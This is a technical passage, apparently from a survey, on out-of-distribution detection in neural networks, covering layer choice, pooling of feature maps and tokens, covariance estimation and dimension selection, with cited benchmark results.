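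- *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of each layer. On one set of questions, performance in Llama-3.1-8B peaked near layer 14 of 32.
- *HD-NDEs* (2025) found that layers 20 and 24 did better overall than the final layer.

The first two used closely related Llama models but got profiles of different shapes, so the profile probably depends on the method and the data as well as the network. None of the three favours the final layer, though trained classifiers have labelled examples of what they should detect, which a novelty monitor lacks.

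A rule for choosing layers should also be tested against several random choices, which takes little compute. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) chose layers for hallucination detection by how much the direction of their average vectors differed between hallucinated and non-hallucinated text. When the experiment was repeated on a small model, SmolLM2, with five attention layers and five MLP layers picked at random, precision, recall and F1 were at least as good as with the chosen layers for every detector tested. This was a single random draw, and detection was weak either way, with F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.35 for the chosen layers.

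### When the final layer is a sound default

The case for the final layer is strongest when novel inputs differ from known ones in the ways the network was trained to distinguish. This is true of a model trained on a wide range of objects that should detect unfamiliar objects, but not of a sentiment classifier that should reject texts on other subjects or a tissue model that should detect images from a new scanner.

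The scoring rule also has to suit the layer. For fine-tuned text encoders, the last layer is a reasonable choice with Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity, but not with IRW depth. For models like CLIP, MCM needs prompts that spread over the known classes. Before trusting the final layer, a builder can test the score on a few obviously foreign images. If these score as more familiar than the known images, as happened with the brain scans, the score may be at fault, and changing the layer might only hide the problem.

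A builder without any OOD examples has a further reason to stay with the final layer. The oracle gained three to five points on text only because it knew which layer to pick, and a wrong guess could lose more than that. With even a small set of realistic OOD inputs, it is better to test each layer than to guess. Transformers make this easy. For example, one pass through ViT-B/16 yields 12 vectors of equal length for each image, so the same type of detector can be fitted to each layer.

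The evidence does not support a single default layer for large language models. The final layer is a natural choice when a linear map turns it directly into the output of interest, as in the robot models. For a monitor that judges the subject of a request, a middle layer and a late layer are both reasonable candidates. The builder should compare them on the model being monitored, because the best depth may differ between Llama-3 and Gemma-2.

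## Pooling feature maps and token sequences

The last convolutional block of a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the ResNet-18 for skin photographs, outputs 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7. Average pooling reduces these 100,352 numbers to 2,048, one per map. Without pooling, a Mahalanobis monitor would need a covariance matrix with about ten billion entries. The unpooled numbers also depend on where things are in the picture. If a mole moves by one grid cell, its activations move too, and a cell-by-cell comparison gives a large distance between two pictures of the same mole.

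Let $a_{c,p}$ be the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$, with $P$ positions in all. The two simplest ways to reduce a channel to one number are its average and its maximum:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} a_{c,p}, \qquad m_c = \max_p a_{c,p}.$$

Neither changes when the positions trade places, which solves the problem of the moving mole. They lose different information, however.

### Local and diffuse changes

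Suppose an anomaly adds 5 to a channel at one of its 49 positions. The channel's average rises by 5/49, or about 0.10. Its maximum may rise by as much as 5, but it stays the same if another position already has a higher value.

Whether a monitor can detect the change depends on how much each number varies between known images. Suppose that the 49 activations vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their average then has a standard deviation of 1/7, or 0.14. Their maximum is typically about 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. The table compares the local anomaly with a faint change that adds 0.5 everywhere, such as a slight haze over the whole picture:

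| Change | Rise in the average | In standard deviations | Rise in the maximum | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at one position | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 at every position | 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 1.1 |

The maximum detects the local anomaly and the average detects the haze. In real feature maps, neighbouring positions tend to vary together, so the average is noisier than in this example and has less of an advantage on faint changes.

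*AgroVisNet* (2026), a classifier of plant diseases, keeps both the average and the maximum for this reason. Its designers expect the average to suit conditions that affect a whole leaf, such as nutrient deficiency, and the maximum to suit spots such as scab. Keeping both doubles the length of the feature vector, here from 128 to 256.

Averaging can also dilute evidence that the classifier needs. The last layer of a ResNet is linear, so averaging the 49 vectors and then computing logits gives the same result as computing logits at every position and then averaging them. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examines the logits before averaging. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of ImageNet classes, the right class appeared at individual positions substantially more often than in the prediction for the whole image. Part of this gap is expected, since every extra position is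 another chance for the right class to appear.

### When known images have the peaks

A novel image may lack the peaks that known images produce, rather than add its own. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, argue that training turns each late channel into a detector for some pattern in the known classes. A known image that contains the pattern activates a few positions strongly, while a novel image lacks the pattern but may cause weak activations across the map.

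For example, a known image might give a channel four activations of 10 and 45 of 0.2, while a novel one gives it 49 activations of 1. Average pooling reduces both maps to 1, but their maxima are 10 and 1. Wan and colleagues observed this pattern in a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Known images had clearly higher maxima than pictures of textures with the same average activation.

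Their score is high for known inputs and compares the maximum with the average in each of the $C$ channels:

$$S_{\text{known}}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\frac{m_c}{\mu_c+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and they set it to 1. The two maps above then contribute 25 and 0.25. When a channel's activations are weak, an $\epsilon$ of 1 is large by comparison, and the ratio comes close to the maximum itself.

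Wan and colleagues multiply this score by an existing one and choose the weighting using artificially corrupted known images. On a MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet, combining it with the energy score reduced average FPR95 from 62.4% to 34.1%. The gain was largest on textures, from 58.1% to 11.7%, and smaller on scenes from Places, from 69.4% to 55.2%. Combining it with ReAct, an energy score that first caps very large activations, made FPR95 on Places slightly worse, from 51.6% to 53.3%.

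The ratio separated known from novel images best just before the final pooling step. In the first layers of the DenseNet, known and novel images had similar combinations of average and maximum, so the argument about peaks applies to late layers. A builder also cannot assume that a high maximum signals novelty, because an unfamiliar object may lower a channel's maximum while a lens defect may raise it.

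### Measured comparisons

Olber and colleagues build their binary patterns from one number per channel, so they tried both kinds of pooling. They report that max pooling worked better and recommend it as the default, arguing that it keeps each channel's strongest response and removes most of the unimportant values. They give no table that compares the two with everything else equal, and their finished detector uses OOD images to choose the pooling separately for each layer.

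*Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, by Olber, Radlak and colleagues, shows four settings that separated known and OOD images with 90% to 100% accuracy. Three of them use average pooling instead of the recommended max pooling. Since these are hand-picked successes, they show only that good results do not require max pooling, not that average pooling is better.

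The supplement also shows that detection accuracy depends on the threshold used to turn the pooled values into bits. At the fifth layer of a VGG-16 trained on pictures of clothing, a threshold at the 30th percentile gave a detection accuracy of 83% for handwritten digits and 67% for noise images. A threshold at the 90th percentile gave 64% and 79%.

*Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques* (Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski, ICCS, 2023) compared average pooling with CroW, a weighted version that multiplies the activations by one weight for each position and one for each channel before summing each map. The tests used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Inputs were scored with the Mahalanobis distance and with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of training vectors around an input with the density around its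 neighbours.

Over these twelve combinations, CroW changed the AUROC by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. Joining the averages of several layers had larger effects, from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 16.6. Walkowiak and colleagues concluded that no feature extraction method was best in every case. They used maximum pooling only as one part of a larger ensemble, so their table does not show whether it works better than average pooling.

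A 2026 comparison does test that choice directly. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, replaced the average of each channel with one of two alternatives and left the scoring rule as it was. One alternative is the maximum. The other adds a multiple of the standard deviation $\sigma_c$ across positions:

$$h_c = \mu_c + \gamma\,\sigma_c$$

The vector stays the same length, and a channel with peaks gets a higher value than a flat one. In the earlier example, with $\gamma = 2$, the map with four strong activations gets 6.4 and the flat map gets 1. The value of $\gamma$ was chosen by adding noise to known images and treating the results as OOD, which gave values from 0.5 to 3 depending on the network and training data.

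Some of their results use DICE, which drops less important weights in the final layer before computing the energy, and others use SCALE, which rescales the activations first. The figures are FPR95 in per cent, averaged over far-OOD datasets:

| Network | Training data | Scoring rule | Average | Maximum | Average plus deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | DICE | 30.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
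| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | DICE | 56.9 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| DenseNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | DICE | 44.9 | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | SCALE | 36.9 | 33.5 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | SCALE | 24.8 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | nearest neighbours | 69.1 | 66.7 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | nearest neighbours | 67.2 | 80.7 | 39.4 |

These results support Wan and colleagues' claim that averaging discards useful information, but not the use of the maximum as a general default. The maximum is clearly better than the average on the ResNet-18 but clearly worse on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. On Swin-B, a transformer that averages its tokens, the maximum improves detection of textures (from 54.5% to 36.5%) but worsens detection of Places scenes (from 81.0% to 87.9%). Adding the deviation helps in all seven rows. On near-OOD data, it also lowered FPR95 from 83.4%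 to 59.0% on Swin-B and from 84.1% to 70.6% on ConvNeXt-B.

It is unclear why the maximum fails on ConvNeXt-B. The activation function probably doesn't fully explain it. Newer networks often use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, but when Hassan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with GELU on CIFAR-10, the maximum still had a lower FPR95 than the average (10.6% against 16.5%). ConvNeXt-B also differs in its normalisation layers, its training data and the scoring rule.

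Hassan and colleagues left out the Mahalanobis distance because of the computation it requires, so the gains may be smaller for a monitor with a stronger scoring rule. On the NINCO photographs, their best FPR95 for Swin-B is 50.6%, while Mahalanobis++ reached 31.3% on the related SwinV2-B. Because the models differ, this is only weak evidence that a better scoring rule can matter as much as better pooling.

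They also tried the median and the entropy of each map, and both did badly, often with an FPR95 above 95%. If a ReLU leaves more than half of a map's positions at zero, the map's median is zero regardless of the other values. Combining the average, the deviation and the maximum brought almost no further gain.

Average pooling is still common in new detectors. *Prototype Fusion* (2026), which compares an input with class averages at several layers, applies it to every layer. One part of the detector in *COMBOOD* (2026), which dates from a 2024 conference, instead reduces the whole input of each activation layer to two numbers, the largest and smallest values across all channels and positions. The detector combines these with the penultimate vector, which makes up for the lost information about individual channels.

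### Gram matrices

Average and maximum pooling treat each channel separately, so they discard information about whether two channels respond at the same position. Suppose one channel has activations (2, 0, 0, 0) over four positions in both of two images, while another has (2, 0, 0, 0) in the first image and (0, 0, 0, 2) in the second. Each channel's average and maximum are the same in both images, but multiplying the two channels at each position and summing the products gives 4 in the first image and 0 in the second.

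A Gram matrix contains this sum for every pair of channels. If the matrix $F$ has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is $FF^\top$. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, also raise every activation to a power $r$ first and take the $r$-th root at the end:

$$G^{(r)}_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{p} a_{i,p}^{\,r}\,a_{j,p}^{\,r}\Big)^{1/r}$$

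Higher powers give more weight to strong activations. Channels with the values (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a diagonal entry of 4 when $r = 1$, but at $r = 10$ the first still has 4 and the second has 1.15. As $r$ increases, a channel's diagonal entry moves from the sum of its squared activations towards the square of its maximum, so a range of powers captures both diffuse and local responses. Sastry and Oore used all powers from 1 to 10 and found that the higher ones improved detection significantly.

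Their monitor stores a range for every entry and class, like the boxes described earlier, and scores a new image in two steps:

1. Measure how far each entry lies outside the range for the predicted class, relative to the limit it crosses. An entry of 5 with a range from 2 to 4 adds (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25.
2. Add up these deviations within each layer, divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out known images, and add the layers together.

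If two channels never respond together in training, both limits are zero and the first step divides by zero, so an implementation needs a small minimum value for the divisor.

For the last block of a ResNet-50, one Gram matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, 21 times the number of values in the feature maps. Sastry and Oore store only the sum of each row, which leaves one number per channel and power. This changed their results by less than 0.5%. With $r = 1$, a row sum adds up one channel's activations over all positions, giving more weight to positions where the whole layer responds strongly.

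Sastry and Oore tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. They report that on far-OOD data the method generally matched or beat the best detectors of 2019, including some that learned from OOD examples. The main tables in *DAVIS* do not include Gram matrices, so those results do not show how well the method works for newer networks.

### Activation histograms

A histogram records how often each range of values occurs, so it covers both strong peaks and weak background. *HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) builds one histogram for a whole layer from the individual products of weights and inputs, $|W_{ij}x_j|$, before the layer adds them up. The last layer of a ResNet-50, with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, has about two million of these products. The histogram leaves out products below a cut-off $\epsilon$, because ReLU units would otherwise fill the lowest bin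 with zeros.

The monitor compares a new image's histogram with the average histogram for the predicted class. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. It warns if the distance is too large at either the final layer or the last convolutional layer. All products in a layer go into one histogram, so the method discards each value's channel and position.

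Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report an average FPR95 of 0.03% over four OOD datasets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, compared with 20.7% for the next best method. However, they chose the cut-offs using those same datasets. With no cut-off at the convolutional layer, FPR95 was 23.3%. All three cut-offs they tried there gave 0.03%, so the exact value hardly matters, but a builder without OOD images would not have known that a cut-off was needed.

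A small network trained on eight classes of CIFAR-10, with deer and ships as novel classes, had a best FPR95 of 24%. The lowest average for a ResNet-50 in the 2026 tables of Hassan and colleagues is 22.8%, over the same four datasets and one more. The near-zero result is so far from later work that it needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

### Keeping every position

Factories use novelty monitors to find scratches, dents and missing parts, which may cover a tiny part of the picture. Detectors for this purpose usually keep the positions apart. Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020), in *PaDiM*, take patch features from several layers of a pretrained network and model their normal variation with multivariate normal distributions. Each position $p$ has its own mean $\mu_p$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_p$, estimated from pictures of flawless products. The monitor computes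 a distance at every position, and the largest becomes the score of the image:

$$S(x) = \max_p\,(z_p-\mu_p)^\top\Sigma_p^{-1}(z_p-\mu_p)$$

This method still reduces many positions to one number, but it scores each position first. The order matters because a value that is normal in one place may be abnormal in another. Suppose a channel responds to metal edges and every picture shows a screw in the centre. The channel's value is about 4 at the screw, while at a given background position it averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a metal chip raises the value at that background position to 3.5, the maximum over the map is still 4, and the average rises by only 0.06. But the value at the chip's position is six standard deviations too high, which gives a squared distance of 36. An inspector can also use the scores at individual positions to locate the defect.

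Separate models for each position work best when the product always lies in the same place. If the screw moves, ordinary metal edges appear at positions whose models were fitted to background. Defard and colleagues therefore also tested their method on unaligned images.

PatchCore, a later method for the same task, is less sensitive to alignment. It stores patch vectors from normal images in one bank and compares each patch of a new image with the most similar stored patch, regardless of position. It can therefore miss a normal part in the wrong place, such as a metal edge in the background. To save space, PaDiM keeps a random selection of dimensions and PatchCore compresses its bank.

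Scoring every position also creates more chances for false alarms. If each of 49 positions exceeded its threshold on 1% of normal images, independently of the others, 39% of normal images would trigger a warning. The threshold therefore has to be based on the largest score in each normal image, not on the scores of individual positions.

Patch methods suit skin photographs less well, because a mole can be anywhere in the picture, and psoriasis may be unusual mainly in its overall arrangement, while each image patch resembles some known lesion. In vision transformers, the vector at a position may also describe other parts of the picture. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* found that background positions in these models often respond strongly to the foreground object's class, and that the response drops when the object is covered. Convolutional networks showed this much less.

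### Pooling tokens

In a text classifier such as RoBERTa, a special classification token at the start of the text plays the part of the pooled vector. The simplest alternative is to average the vectors of all tokens. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the two on a RoBERTa model that they had fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The OOD texts were newsgroup posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the score was the Mahalanobis distance:

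| Tokens | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| classification token | last | 90.48 |
| average of all tokens | last | 93.17 |
| classification token | average of all layers | 94.34 |
| average of all tokens | average of first and last | 98.65 |
| average of all tokens | average of all layers | 99.99 |

Averaging the tokens at the last layer gains 2.7 points. Most of the rise to 99.99 appears only when earlier layers contribute as well.

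One easy far-OOD pair is not enough to choose a pooling method, as wider tests by Chen and colleagues show. Over four known datasets, each paired with several OOD datasets, averaging tokens at the last layer raised the mean AUROC only from 96.7% to 97.0%. For a model that classifies questions, the same change lowered the AUROC from 99.1% to 98.3%. Averaging over all tokens and all layers gave 99.3% overall.

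Its gains depended heavily on the kind of shift. When the OOD texts were IMDB film reviews, which differ from SST-2 in length and style but not in task, AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6%. It rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% for news stories on topics absent from training, and from 97.6% to 97.9% for requests outside the scope of a digital assistant. A builder who wants to catch new topics would gain almost nothing, and one who wants to accept film reviews of any length might get more false alarms, because the monitor separates the longer IMDB reviews from SST-2 more reliably.

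Text length may explain part of these results. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from its pooled vector. The classifiers predicted sentence length with 49% accuracy from the last layer's classification token, 62% from the average of the last layer's tokens, and 91% from the average over all tokens and layers.

Averaging has the same weakness in long prompts as in large feature maps. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt deviate by 5 in some dimension, the average moves by 0.05. Taking the maximum over the tokens avoids this dilution, but the maximum tends to grow with length. The largest of 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.9, and the largest of 500 averages about 3.0. A long but ordinary prompt can therefore look unusual because it has more tokens. To check for this, a builder can compare known and OOD texts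 of equal length, or cut known texts to different lengths and see whether the novelty score changes.

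## How many dimensions to keep, and which

Average pooling gives the skin monitor 512 numbers per photograph, but the scoring rule doesn't have to use all of them. A dimension is worth keeping if novel inputs disturb it. Otherwise it adds only ordinary variation to the score. Each extra dimension also makes the distribution of the training data harder to estimate from a limited number of images.

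### Too few images for the covariance matrix

Suppose the builder has 500 photographs of each skin class and wants a separate covariance matrix for each class. Once the class mean is subtracted, the 500 vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 499 of the space's 512 dimensions. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 13 directions. The matrix then has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by these variances, is undefined.

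A shared covariance matrix uses all 1,500 photographs, which is normally enough to make it invertible, but the estimate can still be poor. If the features were independent with a true variance of 1, the estimated variances along the matrix's own axes would range from about 0.17 to 2.5. The distance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest estimated variances, up to nearly six times too much. Training photographs would have an average squared distance of 512 from their class mean, while new photographs of the same classes would average about 780, so ordinary moles would look novel.

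Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with a much simpler one:

$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance. With an average variance of 1 and $\rho = 0.1$, a variance estimated as 0 becomes 0.1 and one estimated as 2.5 becomes 2.35. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) calculate $\rho$ with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated matrix. Defard and colleagues add 0.01 to every variance instead.

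Shrinkage matters most when data are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested it on user requests and found that, with five examples per class, it beat the plain covariance estimate on every dataset. The plain estimate was competitive when there were ten examples for each of 150 classes, which gave 1,500 vectors for estimating a 768 × 768 covariance matrix. *SSD* (2021) estimated the covariance of OOD data from only one or five images per class, so it combined shrinkage with altered copies of the images.

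Principal component analysis (PCA) makes it possible to reduce the number of dimensions instead. It finds perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and orders them by the variance $\lambda_i$ of the training data along each. In these coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a plain sum:

$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad y_i = u_i^\top(z-\mu)$$

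A monitor can drop terms from this sum. If it keeps 50 directions, a class covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries instead of 131,328, and 500 photographs are enough to make it invertible.

### A small shift among many dimensions

The second problem remains even if the covariance matrix is estimated perfectly. If known feature vectors follow a $d$-dimensional normal distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. A novel skin condition that shifts ten independent features by one standard deviation each would add 10 to the squared distance on average.

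With all 512 features, known photographs have an average score of 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so the shift is only 0.3 standard deviations and the AUROC is about 59%. With just the ten affected features, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The same shift is then 2.2 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to about 88%. The other 502 features carry no information about this condition, and their random variation makes the shift in the ten harder to detect.

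If the builder keeps ten unaffected features instead, the shift doesn't affect the score and the AUROC falls to 50%. Training images show how much each feature normally varies but not which features an unseen condition will disturb, so every method for reducing dimensions involves a guess about what novel inputs look like.

### Keeping the high-variance directions

Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, keep the directions in which known images vary most. They use pretrained CLIP models on new tasks without fine-tuning, and expect such models to have many features that the images in a new task hardly use. If the variance in one direction is 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance, even if the deviation is only noise.

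The method chooses how many dimensions to keep without using OOD data. It calculates the class means and the shared covariance matrix, then keeps the highest-variance directions that together account for 99% of the variance. It lowers the threshold to 95% if the variances fall off slowly, that is, if the last direction needed to reach 95% has more than 1% of the first direction's variance.

Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested three models on four in-distribution datasets, with near and far OOD data for each. The reduced distance beat both the Euclidean and ordinary Mahalanobis distances in 22 of 24 cases. They did not compare it with shrinkage or Mahalanobis++, which also limit the influence of badly scaled directions or vectors. The result shows that directions with tiny variance can harm detection, but dropping them may not be the best remedy.

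### Keeping the low-variance directions

Other experiments favour the directions that ReMaD discards. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) examined the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A classifier that used only the first nine principal components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one that used only components 10 to 512 was 20.5% accurate. Nine is a natural cutoff because the means of the ten classes differ from their common mean in at most nine directions.

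Detection showed the reverse pattern. With house numbers as OOD data, a Mahalanobis distance using only the first nine components had an AUROC of 88.1%, compared with 94.1% for the other 503 and 93.9% for all 512. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the distance works mainly because of information the classifier does not need. A version that ignored the classes also reached 93.9%.

The good result for components 10 to 512 is not very surprising, because removing nine terms from a sum of 512 changes little. The comparison was also uneven, since it set nine components against 503. The experiment shows that the low-variance directions are enough to detect house numbers, but not that each of them is more useful than a high-variance one.

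Rippel and colleagues provide a clearer test on industrial photographs. They fitted a normal distribution to features of flawless products from a pretrained EfficientNet-B4, using shrinkage, and looked for defects. At the seventh of nine feature levels, which did best, the results were:

| Directions kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| all 272 | 96.7 |
| highest-variance directions, 99% of the variance | 93.4 |
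| highest-variance directions, 95% of the variance | 87.1 |
| lowest-variance directions, 1% of the variance | 96.1 |
| lowest-variance directions, 0.1% of the variance | 94.5 |
| lowest-variance directions, 0.01% of the variance (about 16) | 89.6 |

Dropping the directions that hold the last 1% of the variance lowered performance by 3.3 points, while keeping only those directions lowered it by 0.6. This is probably because flawless products vary in lighting or surface pattern, which produces high-variance directions, while a scratch produces combinations of features that flawless products almost never show. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière, 2023) proposes rules of thumb for how few low-variance directions are enough.

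Low-variance directions also cause more false alarms when the threshold comes from the theoretical distribution of the distance. Using a smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should have rejected 4.6% of flawless products. It rejected 10.1% with the high-variance directions, 19.3% with all directions and 29.8% with the low-variance ones, even though the training set included altered copies of each image. The low-variance directions ranked defects above flawless products more reliably, but their estimated variances were too inaccurate for setting a threshold.

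Like ReMaD, Rippel and colleagues apply pretrained networks to new kinds of images, so the setting alone does not explain why they disagree. Shrinkage may account for part of the difference, since it raises the smallest variances and so limits the noise that ReMaD removes. The novel inputs also differ. Rippel and colleagues looked for small defects in familiar objects, while ReMaD used images from other datasets.

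Which directions to keep, and how many, also depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues recalculated FPR95 for several ImageNet models using only the first or only the last $K$ directions. Some models came close to their best result with a small number of high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k did best mainly with low-variance directions. In one model, OOD images stood out more in many individual directions than they did in a related model, yet its FPR95 was no better. A large average difference along a direction is not enough to separate OOD images from known ones if the scores of known images also vary widely there.

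### Scoring what lies outside the main subspace

A third option is to use the high-variance directions only to define what is normal, and to score each feature vector by how much of it lies outside them. The monitor projects the vector onto the main subspace (the span of the first $D$ principal directions) and measures the length of the remainder, called the residual.

In the earlier example with four training vectors, the first feature varies most, so it forms a one-dimensional main subspace. Measured from the training mean, P = (5, 1) has a residual of 0, Q = (2, 2.5) has 1.5 and S = (4, 1.5) has 0.5. Two of the training vectors also have residuals of 0.5, so only Q looks unusual. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the residual involves no division by the variance in each discarded direction, so it does not magnify deviations where that variance is tiny.

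*SubspaceAD* (2026) applies this score to image patches when only a few pictures of flawless products are available. It keeps enough directions to explain a fixed share of the variance. Its probabilistic justification assumes that all discarded directions have the same variance, which replaces hundreds of uncertain variance estimates with one.

The residual does not reveal which known class an input resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, therefore combine it with the logits in four steps:

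1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits have no constant term.
2. Find the main subspace from training images, and put the discarded directions into the columns of a matrix $R$.
3. Multiply the residual's length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the result has the same average on training images as the largest logit.
4. Treat the result as the logit of an extra class, and use that class's softmax probability as the novelty score.

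If the largest logit averages 12 on training images and the residual averages 4, then $\alpha$ is 3, and an input with a residual of 8 gets a virtual logit of 24. Writing $\ell_i$ for the ordinary logits and $z$ for the shifted vector, ViM ranks inputs in the same order as

$$S(x) = \alpha\,\lVert R^\top z\rVert_2 - \log\sum_i e^{\ell_i},$$

which is the scaled residual plus the energy of the logits.

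Wang, Li and colleagues used $D = 1000$ for networks with more than 1,500 features and $D = 512$ for smaller ones, and report that performance changed little over a wide range of $D$. The skin network has 512 features, so $D = 512$ would leave no residual. For networks with fewer features than classes, they suggest setting $D$ to between a third and two thirds of the number of features, which would give 171 to 341 directions here.

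They tested ViM on ImageNet with BiT, a large convolutional network, and with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on more data. These are AUROCs for two OOD datasets and the average over four:

| Network | Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | energy | 81.1 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| BiT | residual | 97.7 | 76.8 | 84.1 |
| BiT | Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| BiT | ViM | 98.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
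| ViT-B/16 | energy | 93.4 | 98.7 | 94.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | residual | 92.2 | 98.6 | 92.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis | 94.2 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViM | 95.3 | 99.4 | 96.2 |

On BiT, the residual detects textures well but does poorly on the plants and animals in iNaturalist, which are closer to ImageNet's classes. The average residual was 8.16 for textures and 4.65 for iNaturalist. Adding the energy helps on both datasets. On the ViT, ViM is barely better than the Mahalanobis distance.

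Later results confirm that ViM is weak on near-OOD data. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measured a near-OOD AUROC of 72.0% for ViM on a ResNet-50, against 76.0% for maximum softmax probability (MSP). On far-OOD data ViM was well ahead, at 92.6% against 85.2%. Mahalanobis++, which normalises the vectors and keeps every dimension, beat ViM on both kinds of data for all three of the paper's main networks, so it is a stronger starting point than scoring the residual.

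### Picking dimensions at random

In the example with ten affected features among 512, random selection makes detection worse. A random set of 100 features contains about two of the ten, so the shift adds only 2 to the squared distance. The standard deviation of that distance is 14.1, so the shift is 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 when the monitor keeps all 512 features. When features are independent and only a few are affected, dropping some at random reduces the shift by a larger factor than it reduces the noise.

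Random selection nevertheless worked well in PaDiM, the detector of Defard and colleagues that fits one normal distribution to each image position. They joined features from three layers of a ResNet-18 into vectors of 448 numbers, then kept either a random subset or the leading principal components. These are AUROCs for deciding which pixels belong to a defect:

| Dimensions | Random selection | PCA |
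|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.7 | 93.5 |
| 200 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| 448 (all) | 97.1 | 97.1 |

Keeping a random subset of fewer than a quarter of the features lowered performance by 0.4 points, and the results hardly varied over ten draws. This suggests that the features are highly redundant or that defects disturb many of them at once. PCA did worse because it kept the directions in which flawless products vary most. Using fewer features also makes the covariance easier to estimate, since each product category has only about 240 images.

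Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-orthogonal Embedding for Efficient Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation*, generalise the idea by projecting the features onto a smaller set of perpendicular directions, each of which can combine several features. They report better results than earlier methods on four anomaly detection datasets.

Random selection can fail when it keeps too few dimensions or when the novelty is subtle. Shin and Kim calculated a Mahalanobis distance in 16 random directions and added it to Mahalanobis++. This did not improve near-OOD detection on ImageNet for any of their three main networks.

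### Sparse autoencoder features

The directions considered so far are derived from the variance of the data or chosen at random. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its directions instead. It encodes an activation vector as a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from that list.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (July 2026) used this method on image classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For a ViT-B/16, they trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features at each of four layers. The encoder sets all but the $k$ most active features to zero, and training minimises the squared reconstruction error. They used $k = 128$ at the two earlier layers and $k = 384$ at the two later ones. Up to 19% of the features are active for any one image, so the description is sparse but not especially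 short.

The monitor stores the average code, or list of feature activations, of each known class at each layer. It uses cosine similarity to compare a new image's code with the average code of the predicted class, then averages the similarities over the layers. A low average suggests a novel input. If an image activates features 1 and 3 equally, while its predicted class usually activates features 1 and 2 equally, the similarity is 0.5, and doubling all the image's activations would not change it.

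On eight OOD datasets with new kinds of content, the method averaged an AUROC of 92.4% for the ViT, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. For a ResNet-50, it averaged 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for ViM, but its FPR95 was slightly worse than ViM's.

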